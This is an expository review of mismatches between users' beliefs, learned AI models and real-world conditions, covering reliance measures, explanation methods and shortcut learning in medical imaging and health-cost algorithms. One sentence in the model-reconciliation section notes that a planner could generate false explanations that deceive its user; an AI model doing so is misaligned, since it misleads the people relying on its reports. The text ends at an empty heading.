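# Mismatches between users' mental models, learned AI models and real domain conditions

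## The user's mental model, the learned model and the domain

A decision system is software that uses a model to recommend or make decisions. In most current systems, a machine learning procedure builds the model from past cases by finding a relation between inputs, such as an applicant's income, and outputs, such as whether the loan went bad. The people who work with these systems have their own views about borrowers or patients, which may differ from the relation in the software, and either may differ from the facts. Researchers therefore distinguish between the user's mental model (a person's internal picture of how something works), the learned model inside the system, and domain conditions (how things are where the system operates).

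A hypothetical example shows how the three can differ. A loan officer at a small bank reviews applications with the help of a credit system. The officer and the system both put the default rate of borrowers with a clean record at 5 percent, but their estimates differ for borrowers who missed one payment in the past year. The officer, who remembers some bad cases, expects 20 percent of these borrowers to default. The system's estimate is 6 percent because its training data come from a few unusually good years. The actual rate is 10 percent. The user–model gap is therefore 14 percentage points (20 against 6), the model–domain gap is 4 (6 against 10), and the user–domain gap is 10 (20 against 10).

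A gap does not always produce a wrong decision. If the bank lends whenever the risk is below 12 percent, the officer wrongly turns these borrowers away and the system rightly recommends them, even though its estimate is too low. If the limit is 8 percent instead, the officer rightly turns them away, even though the officer's estimate is twice the true figure.

The term "mental model" has two uses in this literature. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, use it for the relative importance that a person gives to the factors behind an outcome, which is a picture of the domain. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, use it for the user's understanding of how the system works. The difference matters because understanding the system doesn't necessarily resolve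 a disagreement about the domain. A loan officer, for example, may know exactly how little weight the system gives to a missed payment and still think the weight absurd.

Domain conditions are also harder to pin down than a figure of 10 percent suggests. Kayande and colleagues describe them as a "true model" that generates real-world data and that people can observe only partly, and only afterwards. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, add that people dispute what a domain's reality is, and that it changes over time. Even the ground truth, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model, may be false. A lender that counts a loan as defaulted after ninety days will train a different model from one that waits until it writes the loan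 off.

### What each gap costs

The usual harm from a user–model gap is that good advice goes unused. Kayande and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. When the system's recommendation conflicts with a manager's own judgement, a cautious manager rates the system lower, however accurate it may be. The gap can also lead users to accept bad advice. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that experts who cannot follow a system's logic have trouble detecting its mistakes, and that it becomes harder to settle who is accountable for a decision. The same loan officer may therefore overrule a sound approval and later accept a bad one.

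A model–domain gap produces errors in the system's output. Systematic errors amount to model bias and may fall on one group. For example, a credit system trained on data with few self-employed borrowers can misjudge the self-employed as a class. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace such failures to the data and to the models' limited ability to account for context, and note that biases are harder to see in an opaque model. Unless an organisation notices the errors, it builds them into its daily work. If it does notice, it may abandon the system, along with whatever was useful in it.

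The user–domain gap exists before any software is installed and consists of the mistakes the expert already makes. In the example, an officer who refuses everyone with a missed payment turns away nine people who would have repaid for each one who would not. This gap is a large part of why people want a decision system, but a system does not necessarily shrink it. Experts can lose knowledge as automation takes over their work, a risk that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also mention.

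### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, while reliance is what the user does with its advice. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on research about aircraft, ships and factories, Lee and See describe how beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Users act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An officer may trust the credit system but skip it because the queue is long, or distrust it but follow it because bank policy leaves no choice.

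Attitude and behaviour therefore need separate measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports both how often participants chose to use an AI system's predictions and how willing they felt to rely on it. The researchers expected the two to rise together. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI systems in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

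Lee and See recommend calibrating trust to match the system's capabilities, rather than maximizing it. They recount how pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also be specific. If the credit system has a good record with salaried applicants and a poor one with the self-employed, a single level of trust in the system will be wrong for one group or the other.

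Reliance can be tested more strictly, because each recommendation is either right or wrong. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the credit system is right on 90 applications in 100 and the officer, working alone, is right on 80. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 90 right. Raees and Papangelis would still not call this appropriate reliance, since the officer is merely complying. That is a little harsh, because someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones can do no better than follow whichever of the two is more accurate. But accepting everything limits the officer to 90, and it is safe only while the system stays accurate. If market conditions change and the system gets only 70 right, an officer who still accepts everything does worse than they would alone and has no way of noticing.

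To see reliance in an experiment, researchers usually have participants decide first, then show them the advice and let them decide again. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review did this. When the first decision and the advice already agree, the final decision reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The informative cases are the disagreements, shown here for decisions with one right answer:

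| Officer's first decision | System's advice | Officer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Stays put | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays put | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where their first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their first decision, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only ten of the 22 studies took this approach. Another ten compared the final decision with the advice alone,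 which counts a person as overrelying even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. Twenty of the studies used lay participants, so the results provide limited evidence about working loan officers.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation may cover the whole model or a single decision. For the credit system, a whole-model explanation might be "Across all applications, income and recent missed payments count most," while a single-decision explanation might be "This application scored badly mainly because of the missed payment in March." Neural networks are too complex to read directly, so whole-model explanations of them are approximations. In one technique that Liao and Varshney describe, developers train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the complex one, then show users the simple model.

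Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the output. It might show, for example, that a missed payment added 4 points of risk and ten years in the same job subtracted 2. LIME, a widely used method, produces these scores by making many slightly altered copies of the application, running them through the system and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "Without the missed payment, the system would have recommended approval." An applicant who wants to try again will generally find the counterfactual more useful, while an officer checking the recommendation may prefer the scores.

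Methods like LIME only approximate a model, so their explanations can misreport what it did. An explanation that reports this accurately is called faithful, and American lending law has a similar requirement. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the federal rule that a creditor who refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A plausible reason that played no part in the score would not satisfy the rule. Broniatowski also distinguishes an explanation of how an output came about from an interpretation of what it means for the person who must act. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation may be irregular fuel flow, but the interpretation the driver needs is that the car should go to a mechanic.

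People also explain things to one another, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat this as part of building a system. A data scientist might show loan officers which patterns the credit model has learned, which can narrow the user–model gap. A loan officer might tell the data scientist that the missed payments of one spring followed the closure of a local factory and were a poor guide to the borrowers' habits. Developers can use that information to correct the learned model and so narrow the model–domain gap. An explanation from the system to its user doesn't change the model–domain gap unless somebody acts on it.

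### From MYCIN to the three-gap framework

Computer-generated explanation goes back to MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It used if-then rules that its developers had obtained from medical experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's builders, the explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the code for the rule behind the program's current question. The team saw that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY and added a second command, HOW.

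Scott, Clancey and colleagues demonstrate MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN recorded its goals as a tree. To identify an organism, it needed the organism's category, and one rule for the category depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A physician who typed WHY when asked about this saw the rule, with the conditions already established (the gram stain, the rod shape, the organism's relation to oxygen) and the conclusion that would follow, with a strength of 0.8, or "strongly suggestive evidence". Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the next goal, while HOW moved down to the grounds for a particular fact. For the gram stain, the only grounds shown were that the physician had entered it.

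In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical consultation system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a limit of MYCIN's explanations with a rule that an infection in a patient from the San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. MYCIN could display the rule but had no information about how living in the valley leads to infection. The 20-minute consultations and the lack of computer terminals on the wards also hindered its use.

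MYCIN ran on the same rules that it displayed, so translating a rule into English gave a fairly direct account of its reasoning. Neural networks contain no such rules, so developers now resort to approximations such as LIME.

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) remarked in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that by the 1990s people took it for granted that knowledge-based systems must provide explanations, although no theory justified their use. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the experiments done by then and found that explanations matter to users when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack a specific piece of knowledge that the task requires. For example, a loan officer will probably ask about a recommendation to approve somebody with a missed payment, because it looks anomalous. But an officer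 who makes the same mistake as the system sees nothing odd and has little reason to ask.

Users also skip explanations that take too much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat advised designers to show explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, and to fit them to the case at hand. They based their advice about content on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, which distinguishes a claim, the grounds for it, the warrant that connects the two and the backing that supports the warrant. In these terms, MYCIN's San Joaquin rule was a warrant without backing. Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations with adequate justification to be more persuasive and more trusted.

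Interest in explanation among AI researchers had meanwhile faded, and Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. The three-gap framework came out of marketing research in this period, which was trying to explain why managers ignored models that worked. According to one 2005 report, 5 to 6 percent of retailers used price-optimisation models, and most preferred gut feeling. Kayande and colleagues argued in a working paper that researchers had put great effort into narrowing the gap between model and domain with better statistics, but had neglected the gap between the model and the manager. The published version, *How incorporating feedback mechanisms in a DSS affects DSS evaluations* (Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2009), supported the argument with an experiment on feedback that helps users revise their judgement. Other researchers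 have since applied the framework to machine learning, and one extension has seven gaps.

The original version assumes, as Kayande and colleagues state openly, that the system's model is good and much better than the user's. If so, a user who moves towards the model also moves towards the truth. The borrowers' actual rate is 10 percent, so the loan officer who replaces an estimate of 20 percent with the system's 6 percent reduces the error from 10 points to 4. Had the system's estimate been 40 percent, adopting it would have tripled the officer's error to 30 points.

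## Theory of how the gaps interact and what an explanation can change

### The arithmetic of the gaps

Suppose a weight from 0 to 100 measures how strongly a missed payment predicts default. The true weight is 40, the credit system uses 25 and the loan officer believes it is 35, so the system is off by 15 and the officer by 5. The officer then reads a clear and accurate explanation of the system's weights and adopts 25. This closes the user–model gap of 10 but raises the officer's error from 5 to 15.

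Write *u* for the user's figure, *m* for the model's and *d* for the true one. Whatever the three numbers are,

|*u* − *d*| ≤ |*u* − *m*| + |*m* − *d*|

The user–domain gap is at most the sum of the user–model gap and the model–domain gap. If a user adopts the model entirely, *u* equals *m*, so the user–model gap disappears and the user's error becomes the model's error. Adopting the model therefore helps only if the model's error is smaller than the user's previous error.

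Users may also move only part of the way towards the system's figure. In this example both figures are too low, so every step from 35 towards 25 makes the officer's estimate less accurate. When the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth, a compromise can be more accurate than either estimate. In the earlier example, the true default rate was 10 percent, and the officer estimated 20 percent and the system 6 percent. The midpoint is 13 percent, which is closer to the true rate than either estimate.

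The officer sees the 35 and the 25 but not the 40, and the size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. If the true weight were 20, the officer would be off by 15 and the system by 5, and the same explanation would improve the officer's judgement.

Kayande and colleagues write that when the model–domain gap is small, narrowing the user–model gap improves the user's grasp of the domain "by definition". The inequality supports only the weaker claim that the user's final error has an upper limit. If the system is off by 3, every officer who adopts its weight ends up off by 3, which helps an officer who was off by 15 and harms one who was off by 1. The argument therefore also needs their assumption that the system is much better than its user. Yet in the abstract of the 2009 article, Kayande and colleagues advise designers in general to bring the user's mental model into line with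 the system's, although the value of doing so depends on how good the system is.

A system can also be more accurate than its user overall but less accurate on one point. Suppose the true weights of missed payments, income and time in the job are 40, 40 and 20. The system uses 25, 45 and 30, while the officer believes the weights are 35, 60 and 5. The system's errors add up to 30 and the officer's to 40. If the officer adopts all three of the system's weights, the total error falls, but the error on missed payments triples from 5 to 15.

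### Seven gaps and two directions

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, similarly object that even when a model is generally much better than its users, the user is right and the model wrong in plenty of cases. They studied software that classifies web pages so that advertisers can avoid objectionable ones. A model can pick up biases or accidents of its training set, so a user who asks about an odd decision may discover a flaw that developers can repair. On this view, the user–model gap can be closed by changing the model as well as by changing the user's understanding.

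Martens and Provost also replace the single user with three roles: customers, managers and developers. Each role has a gap to the learned model and a gap to the domain, which makes six gaps, and the gap between the model and the domain is the seventh. The roles need different things from an explanation. A customer may want to know why the software blocked a particular page. A manager has to approve the model for use and answer complaints about it. A developer needs the reasons for specific mistakes, because overall accuracy figures do not show what to fix. Martens and Provost leave aside disagreements between people in different roles.

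Changing a model to match its users' views may move it further from reality, as may changing users' views to match the model. Martens and Provost acknowledge the first risk, since users make errors too, but do not examine it. In the loan example, raising the system's weight from 25 to the officer's 35 cuts its error from 15 to 5 if the true weight is 40, but raises it from 5 to 15 if the true weight is 20. A bank that retrains its system on officers' corrections should check those corrections against repayments where it can.

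The domain may also change. In a footnote, Martens and Provost mention that people may write their pages differently once they know how software finds or processes them, and that a widely used classifier may change what people accept as belonging to a category.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Martens and Provost distinguish between using an explanation to understand the model and using it to understand the world. Their method finds a small set of words whose removal would change a page's classification. For one page that the software classed as adult content, the set included "welcome", which looked like a mistake until they realized that some adult sites open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. They learned something about web pages from an explanation of the model because the model had learned a real pattern. If "welcome" had been a shortcut,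 the explanation would have described the model just as accurately, but a reader who took it as a fact about web pages would have been misled.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Suppose the system relies on postcodes because they happen to predict default. An applicant who moves house may get a different decision without becoming any more likely to repay. The postcode therefore explains why the system denied credit, but not why the applicant might not be creditworthy.

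Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that people easily mistake an explanation of an algorithm's output for an explanation of the outcome it predicts. If an explanation lists "aged 56 or over" behind a high risk of long-term unemployment, that feature raised the algorithm's output, but a reader may conclude that age itself keeps people out of work. In their field experiment at a European public employment agency, counsellors at three job centres saw the six most influential features beside each risk assessment, while counsellors at three others did not. The explanations raised counsellors' relative confidence in the final assessment when the listed features were ones the counsellors already treated as strong causes. Such a match shows that the counsellor and the algorithm agree, but both could be making the same mistake.

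*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng et al., 2022) formalizes the problem with three functions. For each case, *f* gives the true answer, *g* gives the model's answer, and *z* marks whether the two differ. The user has an approximation of each function. Most explanations are derived from *g* alone. The paper shows that such explanations can improve the user's approximation of *g*, but not of *f* or *z* unless the user brings some knowledge of the task. For example, someone who knew nothing about lending could study the system's scores until they could predict its next recommendation, but they still couldn't tell whether that recommendation was wrong.

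To catch errors, users need what Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuitions. Suppose a loan officer knows that a computer failure at another bank delayed thousands of payments in March. If an explanation traces a refusal to a missed payment that month, the officer has a reason to overrule the refusal. But mistaken intuitions lead users to reject good advice. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with the system more often when the task gave them nothing to apply their intuitions to, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. They present these results as support for the theory rather than a direct test of its theorems.

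### Reconciling the user with the model

In automated planning, where software works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, some researchers define explanation as the narrowing of the user–model gap. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from a user who finds a plan odd because the user's model of the task differs from the planner's. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan that works in *M*. The planner's choice is the cheapest in its own model but not in the user's model, *M*<sub>H</sub>:

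*C*(*π*, *M*<sub>H</sub>) > *C*\*(*M*<sub>H</sub>)

A complete explanation is a set of corrections to *M*<sub>H</sub> that turns this into an equality, so the plan becomes the best one in the user's model too.

Their example is Fetch, a robot that may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. To carry a block to another place, the planner has it pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger expects it to skip the tuck, since that plan is shorter. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan, because the four-step plan is then the shortest one that works in the user's model.

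The user still doesn't know that moving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If the user later learns only the first fact, the plan looks faulty again because it seems to lack a separate crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a type of explanation that remains valid whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. For Fetch, it consists of both facts.

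They tested their algorithms on standard planning problems, randomly deleting parts of the planner's model to represent what a user doesn't know. In a block-stacking domain with ten deletions, two or three corrections made the plan optimal. On one problem, the search for corrections took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten. No people took part, and the method assumes that the planner knows the user's model and that the user plans as well as the software does. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that there can be more than one smallest explanation and that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

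Every correction in this theory moves the user's model towards the planner's. That is harmless for Fetch, whose designers know what makes it fall over. But the test for a complete explanation doesn't check the planner's model against the domain. If that model wrongly required a tucked arm, the same correction would pass the test, and the user would learn to expect a useless step. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats the user's mental model as an estimate of the robot's model, which limits the theory to the gap between those two. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a user might argue for a change to the planner's model, but their algorithms only compute changes to the user's. They also warn that a planner could generate false explanations and deceive the user if designers dropped the requirement that corrections agree with the planner's model.

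*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) defines a successful explanation as one that gives the user a mental model that further observations of the system do not contradict. The definition does not include correctness. A contradiction gives the user a reason to revise the mental model, as when the Fetch user learns about the torso. By this standard, an officer who can predict every recommendation has received a successful explanation, even though the system's weight differs from the true value by 15 points.

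### Checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) judges explanations by the decisions people make with them. The goal is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either does alone. The paper argues that explanations of single recommendations achieve this only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer.

A system might be asked whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. A person who receives only the answer "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly and reject it if it crosses a wall. Tracing a valid path confirms the answer, but a faulty path does not prove that no valid path exists.

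A user who can verify a model's answers can accept the correct ones and reject the errors, so even a very poor model can improve the user's accuracy. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies images with 80 percent accuracy and the system with 10 percent. If the person can recognise the system's correct answers, they accept those and classify the other 90 percent of images at their usual accuracy, which raises their overall accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

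Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. Five involved explanations that let users verify the answer, and in all five the team outperformed both the person and the system alone. The other 24 involved explanations that did not allow verification, mostly feature attributions. In 21 of these, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but so did teams that saw only recommendations and confidence scores. All 29 results fit the claim, but they are weaker evidence than they look because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the studies' results.

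They give two reasons why feature attributions rarely help. First, a system can give a plausible reason for a wrong decision. Refusing a loan because of a missed payment looks sensible whether or not this borrower would have repaid. Second, a decision made for a bad reason can still be right, so an officer who notices the bad reason still has to assess the application from scratch.

Chance is a further obstacle in lending. Two borrowers may submit identical applications and receive identical recommendations, yet one repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have helped the loan officer predict which one would default. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should not grade reliance by outcomes, as the usual measures of overreliance and underreliance do. Under those measures, accepting the same recommendation would count as correct for the borrower who repaid and as overreliance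 for the one who defaulted. They prefer to ask whether the officer had reason to expect the system to do better than the officer would alone.

Faithfulness matters little to this argument. Whether a path through the maze is valid doesn't depend on how the software found it, and a faithful list of a thousand weights is useless for checking one answer. Fok and Weld limit the point to isolated decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help users learn a system's abilities over time and help developers find faults.

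### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the claim that verification is essential. They begin with a proof about an ideal agent, one that knows how every combination of features and predictions relates to the outcome and always chooses the best action. Let *R* be the agent's expected score with a given set of information. Because software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, it adds no information about the borrower:

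*R*(features, prediction, explanation) = *R*(features, prediction)

If the agent already has every feature the model used, even the prediction adds nothing. Any benefit to a real officer must therefore come from helping the officer use information they already had. In the maze too, the path was already there, and the drawing only saved the work of finding it.

Guo and colleagues turn this into three measurements, illustrated here with invented figures. The first is how much the full application files could improve decisions. If a bank that approves everyone makes 80 right decisions in 100, and an ideal agent with the files would make 92, the files are worth 12 decisions. If they were worth almost nothing, there would be little point in testing explanations of them. The second is how much the officers could still gain from the files. If an ideal agent that saw only the officers' decisions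 would make 85 right decisions, there are 7 left to gain. The third is the explanation's behavioural value, measured by an experiment that compares officers with and without it. If the explanation raises the number of right decisions from 84 to 86, its behavioural value is 2. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also values information by what it adds to an ideal agent's existing information, both for single cases and on average.

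Guo and colleagues applied their measurements to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, and highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions did not already reflect, and average accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The measurements explain this difference well, but only in hindsight. Random highlights also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points, even though they revealed nothing about the model, which is a problem for any theory of explanation.

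Fok and Weld count the same hotel-review experiment as a failure because people with explanations did not outperform the system alone. Guo and colleagues count it as a success because people did better with explanations than without them. A bank that must keep a human in charge might care about that improvement, while a bank that could automate the decision would want to know whether the officer improves on the system alone.

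Guo and colleagues reply that verification amounts to usefulness only where the explanation directly reveals the right answer. An explanation can also help by showing users when to draw on their own knowledge, for instance by signalling that the model is unreliable. In the case of the missed payment in March, the explanation cannot verify that the borrower will repay, but an officer who knows about the computer failure can see from it what to discount. Fok and Weld acknowledge a similar case, in which a lung-cancer classifier highlights a spot outside the lung. They think such obvious warnings are rare, and the experiments they list support this. Verification is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it, the explanations that researchers have tested have seldom helped a person and a system together outperform the better of the two alone.

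### Evidence for and against a decision

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes changing what the user receives. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose, then offers evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Most explainable systems resemble Bluster. Even an explanation of why the system chose A over B gives the evidence for A and against B but omits the evidence for B.

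Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. A doctor considering basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. Similarly, a loan officer who proposed a refusal would see the best case for approval. Miller cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who formed an early diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

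Miller's position paper reports no test of such a tool. Only three of more than 100 people at one talk preferred Bluster, but preference is a poor guide to how well a design works. In earlier experiments, Miller reports, participants least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. People who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options takes more effort. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

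The evidence would still come from the learned model. If the credit system gives a missed payment a weight of 25 when the correct weight is 40, the officer will see it as weaker grounds for refusal than it is. The approach may make the officer less likely to adopt the system's view wholesale, but it does not reduce the model–domain gap.

### How explanations go wrong

All these proposals depend on explanations that people can understand and use. Martens and colleagues list seven causes of bad ones, with examples from credit scoring:

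| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites stable employment, which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | It cites every available feature, though most had no effect on the decision |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP on the same data and model pick out different features |
| Incoherent | A rejected applicant with no technical knowledge receives SHAP scores |
| Revealing | An applicant learns that an income above $3,000 would have been enough, which gives away the bank's threshold |
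| Unnecessary | An applicant gets a list of 100 features, when $200 more income would have secured the loan |
| Cherry-picked | The bank cites income, job tenure and loan size, and hides that the system would have accepted a man |

Unfaithful and cherry-picked explanations can leave the user with a false picture of the learned model, and so widen the user–model gap. Explanations that reveal too much can instead expose personal data or trade secrets, and incoherent ones can put people off a useful system. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives scores for 20 features and cannot interpret them. The officer believes that income alone explains the refusal and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

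A bank could avoid all seven faults and still mislead its staff. The officer who moved from 35 to 25 had read a faithful, relevant and clear explanation of a model that was wrong. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. This is a sensible condition for understanding an explanation, but the job counsellors gained confidence from such a fit. Martens and colleagues also warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes.

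## Computational tests of learned models against their domain

Developers usually test a learned model on cases held back from its training data, which exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases. But the held-back cases come from the same source and share its peculiarities. A credit system trained on loans from a few unusually good years will look accurate on the held-back loans from those years. Measuring the model–domain gap requires information from outside the original data, such as patients from another hospital or a more direct record of the outcome.

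### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

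A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's. A rule that used only the source, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861. That rule can't distinguish between images from the same source, and when tested on each source separately, the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

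To use such a rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A separate network did this correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It detected the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

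They then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5 percent, and only its division between the two sources changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
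| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was associated with the hospital an image came from, the better the network performed on images from its training hospitals and the worse it performed on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which might have had other causes, such as differences in how the hospitals labelled their images. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

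In a more extreme case during the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in a hurry took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, a researcher who investigated the problem, told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a system trained on such data can recognise which dataset an image came from without learning any pathology.

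DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a system for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain. A second model, trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, also performed well on images from that region and poorly on images from elsewhere.

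The researchers looked for the cause with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold, more than almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches did.

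Testing at a second hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. If more men than women test positive for COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that can tell a patient's sex from the X-ray will seem to detect the disease at both. DeGrave and colleagues found a similar difference in patients' positioning between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

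These networks are small by current standards, but larger models have shown similar faults. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues tested leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks. The models often answered questions about an image correctly even after the researchers had removed it.

### A target that stands in for something else

A model can predict its target accurately and still mislead its users if the target isn't what they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for people with complex health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the software predicts future medical costs instead.

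The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. But Black patients received less treatment for the same illnesses and so cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with their medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

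To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those identified for enrolment from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

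Explanations of individual scores would probably not have exposed this fault, because a list of a patient's past bills and hospital visits is a sensible explanation of a high predicted cost and could be perfectly faithful to the model. The researchers found the bias because they could compare the developers' chosen ground truth with a second measure of need, taken from diagnoses and laboratory results.

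### Treatment hidden in the data

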